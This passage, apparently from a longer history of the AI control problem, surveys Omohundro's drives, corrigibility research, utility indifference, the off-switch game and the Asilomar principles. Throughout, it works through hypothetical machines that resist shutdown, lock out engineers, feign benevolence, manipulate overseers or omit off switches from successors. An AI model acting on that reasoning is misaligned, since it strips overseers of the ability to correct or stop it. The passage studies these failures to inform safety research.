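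Take his example of a chess robot, with some invented numbers. Its only goal is to win as many games as possible, and it expects to win another *G* = 10,000 if it stays on. There is a probability *q* of 1 per cent that an engineer will unplug it tonight for good. The robot could lock the door, which would work with probability *p* and would cost it enough playing time to win *c* = 5 games. If it does nothing, it loses *qG* = 100 games on average. It therefore does better to lock the door whenever

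*p* × *q* × *G* > *c*.

If the lock works half the time, the left side is 50, so the robot locks the door. It does this because its goal is to win games and it can't win any without power, not because it is afraid or values its own existence. Its goal gives no weight to the engineer's wishes, so even one game outweighs them. In Samuel's terms, staying on is a subsidiary intention that follows from the intention to win at chess.

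If the robot is too weak to keep the engineer out, *p* is close to zero and resisting isn't worth the five games. It lets her unplug it and looks docile, although its goal is the same. She would be wrong to conclude that a stronger version would also let her. Yudkowsky and colleagues add that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it became powerful.

If Omohundro is right, leaving out anger and ambition isn't enough to produce the docile machine that Good's 1965 argument depended on. Designers also have to make the machine accept being switched off, a property that later researchers called corrigibility.

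The robot would protect its goal for the same reason. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagined someone trying to change the robot's goal so that it also plays checkers. The robot would resist because it would then play less chess. Gandhi refuses the pill by the same reasoning, but the robot's refusal blocks a harmless change that its owners want.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 talk, described exceptional cases in which a system might change its own goals. It might delete part of its goal to save storage space, for example, or give itself a real desire for revenge, and reveal it, to deter attackers.

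In the same talk he called forbidding machines to improve themselves "a hopeless task". If people block a machine's access to its code, he said, it will treat the barrier as a problem to solve. If they give it a revulsion against changing itself, it may build another machine to do the work better. This is a good objection to a ban that conflicts with the machine's goals. It is weaker against a controlled ascent, because a machine that slows down to serve its own goal has no reason to try to avoid the delay. But a goal such as winning at chess gives it no reason to slow down, so the designers would first have to give it a goal that does.

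### Systems without one fixed goal

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University project blog, calls the alarm about Omohundro's argument misguided. It treats the argument as a description of existing kinds of AI. In his talk, Omohundro said the argument applied to all the designs at the conference, but only once they had become powerful enough. An ordinary chess program considers only moves on a board, so it cannot plan to prevent anyone from switching it off. The argument requires a system that has a model of the outside world, including its own switch, and can act on that world.

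It also needs one that pursues the same goal consistently over a long time. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* objects that actual designs for general AI, such as OpenCog, are "big, messy systems". They have several human-like drives, imperfect rules of thumb and no single overriding goal. Such a system might guard its switch only some of the time.

Omohundro replied that inconsistent preferences waste resources, so a system that improves itself will remove them. Suppose a traveller prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. He could drive in circles forever, wasting time and fuel and ending up no better off. A self-improving system would find and repair such a weakness, even if nobody was exploiting it yet. It would eventually behave as if it were maximising a single measure of value.

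This reply is only partly convincing. The traveller could become consistent by giving up any one of his three preferences, so a system that repaired itself might end up with any of several goals. A consistent goal also doesn't have to be long-term. If the chess robot cared only about the game in progress, *G* would be at most 1, and locking the door would never be worth five games. A robot that consistently preferred to be off whenever its owner wanted it off would be just as rational as one that wanted to win forever. Omohundro's argument works best for a system with a long-term goal that doesn't include obeying people, and it doesn't show that every advanced system will have such a goal.

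However, the objection does little to support hopes for Friendly AI. If a messy system has no fixed goal that would make it resist correction, it also has none that would keep it friendly while it rewrites itself. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) think it unlikely that any method can guarantee friendliness in advanced systems.

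## From docility to corrigibility: the control problem made precise, 2010 to 2016

If nobody can guarantee that a self-improving machine will have the right goals, its makers need a way to limit or correct it once they find a mistake. Between 2010 and 2016, philosophers and computer scientists tried to work out how to do this. They replaced Good's word "docile" with lists of required properties, and then with small mathematical models that show when a machine would let somebody switch it off.

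### Limiting a machine or shaping its aims

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument for an intelligence explosion what Goertzel (2015) calls a "full-on analytic-philosophy treatment". Chalmers divided the possible safeguards into internal constraints, mainly on a machine's values, and external constraints on its contact with people. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom similarly distinguished "capability control", which limits what a machine can do, from "motivation selection", which shapes what it aims to do.

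*Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of part of the book, lists several kinds of capability control. People can limit a machine's contact with the outside world, keep it weak or short of information, arrange its surroundings so that it benefits from cooperating, or set tripwires that shut it down if it passes a set limit. Yudkowsky's counter, which stopped a program after 50,000 improvements, works much like a tripwire.

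The companion summary, *Superintelligence 14*, describes four kinds of motivation selection, and earlier writers had suggested versions of most of them. People can write the right values into the machine directly, as Asimov's laws do. They can give it aims so modest that it has no reason to affect most of the world. They can give it a method for working out what people value, much like Good's 1982 idea of asking a machine to solve ethics. Or they can start with someone whose motives are decent and make that person more intelligent, as Vinge hoped to do.

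Good's docility condition draws on both of Bostrom's categories. Whether the machine is "docile enough to tell us" how to control it is a matter of motivation, but its answer might be a limit on its capability, such as a cable people could cut. Good was therefore relying on the machine's willingness to answer one question honestly to provide every other kind of control.

Good's order of events was also risky, because in it people ask for the method of control only when the machine already exists. According to an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Bostrom held that people must have either kind of control in place before a machine becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it may have a decisive advantage over them.

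Bostrom also divided the control problem into two parts. A sponsor has to make sure the developers do what he wants, and the developers have to make sure the machine does what they want. Hibbard had worried about the goals sponsors would choose. The technical work that followed Bostrom's book was almost entirely about how developers could control the machine.

Motivation selection assumes that a machine can be highly intelligent and still have whatever aims its makers chose. Chalmers pointed out that philosophers disagree about this. On David Hume's view, a perfectly rational being could have any aims, but Immanuel Kant thought that a fully rational being would also be moral. If Kant was right and greater intelligence makes a machine more rational, a very intelligent machine might reject the aims its makers gave it and adopt better ones. Chalmers leaned towards Hume. People who can't decide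 should probably plan as if Hume was right, because if Kant was right, the machine would be less likely to need humans to give it good aims.

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that shared values matter so much. *Superintelligence 13* reports his view that people trust their neighbours because they live under the same institutions, and that machines could keep the peace in the same way. This is true of neighbours, who are about equally strong. But Chalmers replied that a machine with different values and much more power than people would have little incentive to obey human laws.

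Some of Bostrom's readers thought the problem was exaggerated. The science writer Brian Clegg suggested that people could stop an AI by shutting down the power station. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, expected engineers to reprogram any AI whose decisions they disliked, and found it hard to imagine them building one that nobody could alter. But Omohundro's argument doesn't require anyone to build such a machine on purpose. His chess robot locks the door because it calculates that doing so will win it more games.

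### What a correctable machine has to do

In October 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, took up this difficulty, announcing in *New paper* (2014) "a new problem area in Friendly AI research" called corrigibility. Soares and Fallenstein wrote the paper itself, *Corrigibility* (2015), with colleagues including Yudkowsky and the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong. It accepts Kelly's point for simple systems, which engineers can easily program to stop at the press of a button. The problem arises when a system is clever enough to consider disabling the button, talking its programmers out of pressing it, or building another system without one.

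Soares and colleagues require a corrigible system to do at least four things:

1. It tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps them.
2. It does not manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least reports the fault.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even when it modifies itself or creates new systems. It may therefore create new systems only if they are corrigible too.

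The last requirement supplies what Good's sentence lacks, a condition that each machine must pass on to its successor.

Chalmers had proposed a simpler way to keep people involved at each step. The first machines would place a strong negative value on creating successors, so that people could study each generation before deciding whether to allow the next. He called this a "cautious intelligence explosion" and admitted that it was far from foolproof. A machine designed to avoid building successors might still rewrite itself. Omohundro had described the reverse, a machine that avoids changing itself and so builds another one. A rule would have to cover both self-modification and the creation of successors, as the fourth requirement does.

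Corrigibility also gives the programmers more authority than Yudkowsky had given them in 2001. His Friendly machine would pause if they asked, but it would judge whether their reasons were good enough. A corrigible system cooperates with whatever its creators *regard* as a correction, so they can overrule it even when it is right. This suits anyone who thinks people are entitled to decide, but it offers no protection against creators with bad intentions, who could use the same power to make a decent machine cruel.

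At the same time, the paper keeps Yudkowsky's objection to restraints that a machine has an incentive to remove. Suppose programmers add a penalty for deception. A machine that still benefits from misleading them will look for ways to influence their beliefs that fall outside the penalty's definition of "deception". Soares and colleagues compare this to a toaster that burns bread, which a sensible engineer would not fix by adding a cooling element to compete with the heating coil. They want a machine with no incentive to deceive, and consider failure to achieve this reason enough to abandon a project.

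A corrigible machine mainly has to accept correction, and doesn't have to obey orders in general. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, rejects a machine that follows every order precisely, because orders can conflict, human language is ambiguous and some people give malicious orders. Corrigibility's narrower requirement avoids many of these problems, but even the order to shut down is ambiguous. If the machine is halfway through constructing a building, halting the cranes at once might endanger people nearby, while taking the building down safely might keep parts of the machine running for days.

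### Making a machine indifferent to its button

Soares and colleagues then studied a much smaller problem, a machine with a single shutdown button. They wanted to find out whether any set of goals would make the machine shut down when told to, without giving it a reason to prevent or provoke the order. They did not expect anyone to install such a button on a real superintelligence.

The obvious solution, rewarding the machine for shutting down once somebody has pressed the button, can give it a reason to control whether anybody does. Suppose it expects to achieve 100 units of its normal goal if it keeps running, and there is an even chance that the programmers will press the button. If the reward is 0, the machine expects 50 units on average. Jamming the button would use up 5 units but leave it with 95, so it does that. If the reward is 200, the machine expects 150 on average but could get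 200 by making sure that somebody presses the button. Soares and colleagues warn that a machine that couldn't press the button itself might deliberately cause harm to make the programmers press it.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends machines that aim to be shut down. It argues that such a machine, if it escaped human control, would press its own shutdown button and do nothing more. The paper treats manipulation as the major challenge for this proposal but concludes that it is not so serious. That seems fair if the machine can easily reach the button, but it is less reassuring if the machine can influence people and cannot reach the button.

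In the example, a reward of exactly 100 would remove both incentives. But if the machine wins a lottery and can now achieve 1,000 units by running, a reward of 100 is far too low, and the machine again has a reason to jam the button.

Armstrong's answer, called utility indifference, is to recalculate the reward for every action the machine considers. Let *N* be its score on the normal goal and *S* its score on a separate goal of shutting down safely. If nobody presses the button, the machine gets *N*. If somebody does, it gets *S* plus an adjustment *f*, where

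*f* = E[*N* | not pressed] − E[*S* | pressed].

E stands for the average score the machine expects in each case. The first part of *f* adds the score the machine would have expected from running, and the second part subtracts the score it expects from shutting down. Its expected total is therefore E[*N* | not pressed] whether or not somebody presses the button, so it won't give up any of that score just to change the chance of a press. Once somebody has pressed the button, *f* is fixed, and the machine does best by scoring well on *S*, which means shutting down.

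However, Soares and colleagues showed that their version of this technique does not protect the button when the machine builds something new. They imagined a machine that writes the software for heavy equipment on a construction site. Suppose, with invented numbers, that making the equipment obey the button would lower the machine's normal score from 100 to 99. After a press, *S* is 0 if the equipment obeys and −1,000 if it doesn't, because the cranes keep swinging after the main computer has shut down.

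With obedient machinery, *f* is 99 − 0 = 99, so the machine expects 99 whether or not somebody presses the button. With disobedient machinery, *f* is 100 + 1,000 = 1,100, which cancels the 1,000 lost in the disaster and leaves the machine with 100. It therefore builds the disobedient machinery to gain one unit. Soares and colleagues prove that it would do the same however small the gain and however great the harm.

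This matters more for self-improving machines than for construction sites. A machine with this design would shut down when told to, but it would leave the shutdown button out of its successor if that made the successor even slightly better at the normal goal. Arbital's reference page *Utility indifference* lists keeping the button through self-modification among the technique's aims, so the design fails at one of its central tasks. It fails because the minus sign in the adjustment rewards the machine more when shutdown goes worse. LessWrong's *Utility indifference*, which describes a related version, says that any minus sign in front of a goal should raise immediate suspicion.

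The machine can also use the button to avoid bad news. Suppose its normal goal gives it 10 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so E[*N* | not pressed] is 10, and the adjustment gives the machine 10 after tails as well. The machine therefore prefers to build the arm, even though the arm has no effect on the coin. A machine that couldn't reach its button might commit itself to doing something destructive after every bad outcome, so that people would press it.

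Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the problem with the coin. They found the problem with successors harder. They had required the machine to pursue its normal goal exactly as before until somebody pressed the button, and such a machine won't devote any resources to preserving the button. But they couldn't say how much it should devote. If it had to put preserving the button above everything else, it might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Armstrong's own version avoids the failure with successors but makes the machine act as if it had false beliefs, so it may take bad gambles.

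They concluded that nobody had yet solved even this small problem. Corrigibility nevertheless became a recognised line of research, and Bostrom (2017) listed it among the technical research agendas on slides for a talk that January.

### Why an uncertain robot asks first

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts with Turing's remark about turning off the power and asks when a machine would allow it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted the machine to treat a press of the off switch as information, whereas utility indifference makes the machine treat it as neither good nor bad.

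The game has two players, a robot and a person. The robot aims to do what is best for her but doesn't know exactly what that is. It is considering an act whose value to her, *u*, may be positive or negative. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the set-up as if Nature first drew *u* and showed it only to the person. The robot can act at once, which bypasses her control and produces *u*. It can switch itself off, which produces 0. Or it can tell her what it intends to do and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

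Assume first that she never makes a mistake. She allows the act when *u* is positive and stops it when *u* is negative, so waiting produces *u* or 0, whichever is larger. This is written max(*u*, 0). Whatever *u* turns out to be, max(*u*, 0) is at least as large as *u* and at least as large as 0. The same must be true of the averages, so

E[max(*u*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*u*], 0).

The left side is the value the robot expects from waiting, and the right side is the value it expects from the better of acting at once and switching itself off. Waiting is therefore never worse, and it is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of *u*, because the person might then prevent a mistake.

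Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to throw out a box of old papers. There is a 0.6 probability that the owner would be glad of the space, which is worth +10 to her, and a 0.4 probability that she treasures the papers, in which case throwing them out is worth −20. If the robot throws them out without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it asks and she always decides correctly, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so it should ask.

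Now suppose that she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whichever kind of papers they are. The good act goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and the bad one with probability *e*. Asking is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e* = 6 − 14*e*.

This is positive as long as *e* is below about 0.43, so even a rather careless owner is worth asking. The result depends heavily on how sure the robot is to begin with:

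| Probability that the act is good | Value of acting without asking | Value of asking a faultless person | Asking is best if her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | never strictly best |

A robot that is certain what a person wants gains nothing by asking her, even if she never makes mistakes. If she might say no by mistake, the robot does better to bypass her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that a robot that believes it knows what she wants will leave its off switch alone only if it expects her to make no mistakes.

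They also calculate the incentive for a robot whose belief about *u* follows a bell curve with average *μ* and variance *σ*². Its gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other two choices, is

*Δ* = *σ*²*r* − |*μ*|*c*.

Here *r* measures how strongly the person's permission depends on the real value of the act, and *c* is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot defers only because her decision gives it information about the act's value. If she pressed the switch at random, *r* would be zero and the robot could only lose by waiting.

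### When the robot stops asking

The bottom row of the table, where the robot is certain of what people want, is a problem for any machine that learns. As the machine finds out more about what people want, it moves toward that row and has less reason to ask them. Yudkowsky's Friendly machine would reach a similar point once it could anticipate everything its programmers might tell it. If the machine's confidence is justified, people still get what they want, although they no longer have a say in what it does.

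If the confidence is mistaken, nobody gets what they want. Soares and colleagues had already described such a case in 2015, when they considered uncertainty as a remedy. In their example, programmers build a machine to maximise everybody's inner satisfaction, and expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The machine is uncertain whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and will accept evidence on that question. But it is certain that satisfaction is the goal, so it resists anyone who tries to stop the drugging by turning it off.

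In terms of the game, the programmers have given this robot the wrong range of possibilities. Suppose it believes that an act's value, *u*, is either +5 or +10, when the true value is −20. The robot is uncertain, but it doesn't think *u* could be negative, so it expects to gain nothing by asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues name this kind of error as a subject for future work. The old difficulty seems only to have moved, since designers who can't write down the right values now have to write down a range that includes them. That is easier, though nobody can be sure of having done it.

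Designers could try to make the robot safe by making it extremely unsure of everything. It would then ask more readily, but it would also choose worse proposals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches its evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more options. Vinge had expected safety rules to make machines less capable. Extra uncertainty would do the same, so competition would push designers towards confident robots.

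Human error is at least as serious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that if a self-driving car takes a toddler to preschool alone, it would be irresponsible to give the toddler a big red off switch. The car can determine well enough what it should do, and the child can't tell good driving from bad. They model people as erring mostly when little is at stake. That assumption is reasonable for boxes of papers, but much less so for an engineer judging a design by a machine far cleverer than she is, where the most important decisions may also be the hardest to understand.

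A robot's response to such a person depends on its first guess. If she decides by tossing a coin, *e* is 0.5. The robot with the box of papers then expects −1 from asking, so it switches itself off and does no damage. But a robot that is 90 per cent sure its act is good expects 7 from going ahead and only 3.5 from asking, so it goes ahead. People are thus most likely to lose their veto where they most need it, over a confident machine whose plans they can't follow.

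The game also assumes that the robot can learn about *u* only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, use that source, and then decide for itself. Suppose the household robot could learn for certain from the owner's diary whether she treasures the papers. Reading the diary would be worth 6, while asking her would be worth 6 − 14*e*, so the robot would do better to disable its switch and read the diary unless she never makes mistakes.

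In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2018) makes a more basic objection. The robot in the game leaves its off switch working because its interests match the person's, and Gans argues that if their interests don't conflict, there is no control problem to solve. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would disable the switch. This fairly describes what the game leaves out, but it doesn't make the result trivial, since the household robot has exactly the same goals as its owner and would still ignore her if it were too confident in its own judgment.

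Goertzel argued that Bostrom and Yudkowsky treat dangers of machines that maximise a reward as dangers of AI in general. His complaint also applies to the models of Soares and colleagues and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Both models describe machines that maximise some score, so the proofs have little bearing on systems that don't. Soares and colleagues admitted that a solution might require giving up this framework entirely, but they did not know what could replace it.

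The off-switch game has one robot and one decision, so it doesn't cover a robot that designs another. Gans considered that case, after quoting Good's argument without its docility clause. He assumed that a machine can improve itself only by switching on other machines that specialise in particular tasks. A machine built to make paperclips could switch on one that specialises in gaining power, but the second machine would keep everything it gained and contribute nothing to making paperclips. The first machine would have the same control problem with the second that people have with the first, so Gans concluded that it would not switch the second one on.

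Gans's assumption rules out Good's suggestion that such a machine could improve itself instead, but Gans supports the assumption only with the economic argument that specialists learn faster. The machine also has a reason to hold back only as long as it can't make its successor share its goal. If it learned how, it would have solved the control problem for itself.

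## The Asilomar principles of 2017 and the meetings before them

Soares, Hadfield-Menell and their colleagues assumed that the control problem deserved serious work, but many AI researchers did not, and some thought it was science fiction. Three meetings between 2009 and 2017 brought the question to these researchers, and the last produced a public rule about self-improving machines.

### A sceptical panel

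In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) commissioned a study of AI's long-term effects on society. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University chaired a panel of 25 people, including the AI researchers Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Margaret Boden. The terms of reference mentioned Good's "intelligence explosion" and Vinge's "singularity". The panel was to respond to concerns about a loss of human control and consider whether guidelines for research would be useful.

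Most of the members met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. The group that studied these fears suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. But the members also wanted more research on understanding and verifying what complex systems might do. Some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and a classification of its possible forms, so that researchers could estimate how likely and how dangerous each one was.

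These recommendations are hard to reconcile, because the panel could hardly reassure the public that an intelligence explosion was unlikely if nobody had defined one well enough to estimate its likelihood. Horvitz and Selman described the idea as computers that "one day begin designing computers that are more intelligent than themselves", which doesn't specify how fast this would happen. A sceptic might doubt that machines will ever do this, that the gains would come quickly, or that people would lose control. Someone who doubts only the speed has little reason to feel comfortable about control, because people can also lose it slowly.

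The interim report gives no probabilities and few reasons. The main reason seems to be that AI was advancing gradually, at a pace its researchers found "somewhat disappointing". That was a fair reason to expect a long wait, but it has no bearing on who would be in control when the wait ended.

A second group of panellists, which dealt with shorter-term problems, recommended research on smooth transitions between automated reasoning and human control, and on machines that can explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties. A pilot who takes over from an autopilot in trouble needs both, so this research would be useful even if machines never design their successors.

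### A change of mood in Puerto Rico

The Future of Life Institute, which Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others had set up in 2014, held a conference in San Juan in January 2015. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) explains that the organisers kept journalists out so that people could speak candidly. Horvitz, Selman and the three founders of the AI company DeepMind helped to organise the conference. In a session titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and the businessman Elon Musk gave talks, and Vinge and Yudkowsky sat on the panel.

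In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for his talk, Selman described how opinion had changed since 2009. The earlier panel had seen no great urgency, and the warnings, which came from outside the field, had seemed alarmist. Now a "good fraction" of AI researchers thought progress was accelerating dramatically. Selman's main explanation was that machines were finally starting to see and hear. Researchers had spent decades on planning and reasoning methods that assumed somebody would supply information about the world, and they could now put those methods to use. He added that nobody had predicted the success of neural networks, which many researchers had abandoned.

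The faster progress was a good reason to distrust the reassurances of 2009, which had assumed slow progress. It was weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion, since recognising a cat does not bring a machine much closer to designing a better one. But the researchers had misjudged their own field over only five years, so their forecasts in either direction deserved less weight.

An open letter followed the conference. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge research centre, dates it to 11 January. The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommends more research on making AI robust and beneficial, and adds that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It does not mention self-improvement or an off switch. The signatories included the neural network pioneers Yann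 LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, Yudkowsky and his critic Hibbard, and at least eight members of the 2009 panel. They could all agree because the letter did not commit them to any view about what machines would become.

### Can the builder still fix it?

The more specific claims were in a document attached to the letter, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015). It divided the research into four areas. Verification addresses the question "Did I build the system right?", and validity addresses "Did I build the right system?". Security means keeping intruders from manipulating the system. Control addresses the question "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?"

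Their example of a robot vacuum cleaner shows why the first two questions differ. The owner tells it to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again and again. An engineer could prove that this robot meets its specification. Control matters when the owner comes home, sees what has happened and wants to change the instruction.

Russell and his co-authors wrote only that, in the near future, it "may be desirable" to keep meaningful human control over some systems, especially vehicles and weapons. For the long term, they discussed Omohundro's argument about self-protection and said that research on corrigible systems "appears tractable and useful". This was optimistic, since Soares and colleagues had not managed to design a safe shutdown button.

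"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" treated self-improvement as a topic within verification. It cited Good's 1965 paper in connection with systems that modify themselves, perhaps many times in succession, and described an obstacle that follows from the logician Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Suppose machine A will build machine B only if A can prove that B is safe, and B takes only actions it can prove safe. A then has to show that B's proofs can be trusted. If B uses the same rules of proof as A, A must prove that its own rules never lead to a false conclusion. Gödel's work implies that no consistent set of rules strong enough for arithmetic can prove this about itself.

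A could still vouch for a B with weaker rules. But B could then vouch only for a C with still weaker rules, and by J the rules might be too weak to support much reasoning. Russell and colleagues did not know whether anyone could overcome this problem. Because it concerns mathematical certainty, engineers could still test J themselves and accept good evidence that it was safe, but they would have to be involved at every step.

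Russell and colleagues argued that this research was worth funding even though an intelligence explosion might never happen. The probability had only to be non-negligible, just as people insure their homes against fires that will probably never happen. They recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933. They also quoted the 2009 panel, including its scepticism, because even the sceptics had recommended research.

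The insurance argument works well for research, which is cheap, but is less persuasive for restrictions. If a house worth £300,000 has a one in a thousand chance of burning down this year, its owner might reasonably pay £300 for insurance, but he would not give up cooking to reduce the risk. To justify strict rules for a whole kind of machine, one has to show either that the danger is fairly likely or that the loss would be so great that even a small chance of it warrants them.

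### What the organisers took from 1975

Asilomar was already famous for a meeting of biologists. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford proposed putting genetic material from a monkey virus into a virus that infects gut bacteria. Blue and Hogan (2024) recount in *Getting democracy wrong* how concern about such experiments led a committee under Berg to call for a moratorium in 1974. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at Asilomar to decide how to lift it. They graded experiments by estimated risk and set safety guidelines to match, according to Quartz. The next year the US National Institutes of Health turned the containment principles into guidelines for the research it funded.

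In 2009 Horvitz and Selman borrowed the location of the biologists' 1975 meeting and its idea that scientists have a social responsibility, but wrote that "the symbolism stops there". AI had neither the fast-moving experiments nor the moratorium that the biologists had faced. By 2015 Selman also doubted the comparison because the 1975 experiments put laboratory workers and the public in immediate danger, which physical containment did a good deal to reduce. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban lethal autonomous drones, but that restricting the underlying technology, such as face recognition, would be much harder because it has many other uses. He preferred safeguards inside the systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or separate AI modules that "watch" over a running system.

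In January 2017 the Institute held its Beneficial AI conference at Asilomar. Like the biologists, the participants were experts drawing up public principles for their own field. But they had not paused their work, whereas the biologists had stopped certain experiments before asking when it would be safe to resume. The AI researchers also did not grade systems by risk, and they had no funding agency ready to turn their principles into conditions of funding.

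### A list that nine in ten could accept

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers made the list. They read reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI, collected the opinions in them, and looked for overlaps that could serve as principles. They then surveyed the people they had invited and substantially revised the list. At the conference, small groups discussed each principle, proposed several new ones, and sometimes produced rival versions of the same one. A final survey measured support for every version. The organisers kept 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 per cent of participants.

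Their account leaves out the rejected versions and the votes, so it doesn't show whether a stricter rule on self-improvement failed. But the 90 per cent threshold would have made such a rule hard to pass. If 95 of 100 voters accepted "strict safety and control measures" and 80 accepted "outside inspectors must approve every new version", only the first would pass. The threshold favours wording that people with different plans can all accept, so it is useful for finding out what the field agrees on but less suitable for deciding what would be safe.

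Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), written by a blogger who attended, calls most of the principles "generic platitudes" and describes a lunch session at which the participants debated them. Some rolled their eyes and others became very emotional. A Harvard philosophy professor led the blogger's table to what seemed in hindsight the obviously correct answer, while other tables, he heard, "did everything short of come to blows". People seldom fight over real platitudes, so the participants were probably thinking of the different policies that the same words might later support.

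The blogger also thought the conference had persuaded everyone that everyone else valued research on aligning AI's goals, "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". This may have been the most useful effect of the meeting. He repeats a story from one of the talks about a postdoctoral researcher who studied AI safety in secret so that his professor would not find out, and later learned that the professor was doing the same. Both already took the subject seriously and only needed to know that they could admit it in public.

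### Who chooses what to delegate?

The final text of Principle 16 in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), headed "Human Control", gives people the choice of "how and whether" to hand decisions over to AI systems, which are to serve "human-chosen objectives".

The word "whether" allows people to refuse to delegate a decision, and "how" allows them to attach conditions. Because both are choices, the principle lets people delegate any decision, and Weizenbaum would have found it too permissive. "Humans" could mean a company's engineers, its customers or a whole electorate. If three engineers decide to let a machine run a city's electricity network, humans have chosen, even though nobody asked the people who live there.

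The principle also covers only the choice to delegate, not the ability to take a decision back. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Institute, gave Gizmodo an example of why this matters. He usually lets Google Maps choose his route. After a mudslide, he sat in stationary traffic for an hour while the app kept showing a 48-minute trip. He eventually ignored it and took a roundabout way home, which saved him hours. He concluded that people should keep track of which decisions they delegate and which they want to keep.

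Aguirre could take the decision back from the app because he could see that traffic had stopped and he still knew the way home. Someone who had followed the app for twenty years might not know the way. And if a machine is designing its own successor, people may have no sign as clear as stopped traffic, because they may not be able to tell from the design that anything has gone wrong.

The phrase "human-chosen objectives" at the end of Principle 16 seems to rule out a machine that sets its own aims, but a machine can pursue an objective people gave it and still resist being switched off. Omohundro's chess robot does this when it locks the door so that it can keep pursuing the one objective its owners gave it.

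### Which machines need strict control?

Principle 22, "Recursive Self-Improvement", is in the last part of the list, on longer-term issues. It requires "strict safety and control measures" for any AI system "designed to" improve itself recursively or make copies of itself, if the process "could lead to rapidly increasing" ability or numbers.

"Designed to" makes the rule depend on what the builders intended. Suppose a laboratory builds a program to find faults in other people's software, and it turns out to be good at improving the code used to train it, which nobody designed it to do. Or suppose thousands of firms use an AI coding assistant, including the laboratory building its successor. Improvement then runs through a whole organisation, no single part of which was designed to improve itself. The overall arrangement, which the laboratory did design, could sensibly be counted as an "AI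 system", but a laboratory that wanted to avoid the rule would say it isn't one.

The word "could" extends the principle to any system that might take off, even if it probably will not. However, somebody has to judge that possibility before running the system. A member of the 2009 panel who did not believe in an intelligence explosion could sincerely conclude that no existing or planned system met the condition.

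The word "rapidly" in the principle excludes slow improvement. A machine that becomes 10 per cent more capable each day will be nearly seven times as capable after 20 days. At 10 per cent a year, it will reach the same point in 20 years, perhaps without ever falling under the principle. Yudkowsky recommended a controlled ascent for even the most primitive self-improving program, which did not require a forecast of how fast the program would improve.

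The principle goes further than Good did by also covering machines that only make copies of themselves. If a program and all its copies each make one new copy a day, there will be more than 1,000 after ten days and more than a million after twenty, even if none is cleverer than the first. A switch that stops one copy would be of little use, so control might mean preventing the copying in the first place.

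This is one of only three of the 23 principles that use the word "must", but the drafters did not specify who must act. The duty might fall on the programmer, the laboratory, a regulator or even the machine itself, which could apply a brake of the kind Yudkowsky had proposed. If the measures are missing, anyone blamed can claim that the duty was not theirs.

The principle doesn't define "strict" either. A laboratory that logs every change its system makes and reads the log once a month could call its measures strict. So could one that runs its system on isolated computers and requires two engineers to approve each new version. The biologists of 1975 had made the equivalent word more definite by listing types of experiment and what each required.

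### Human command by combination

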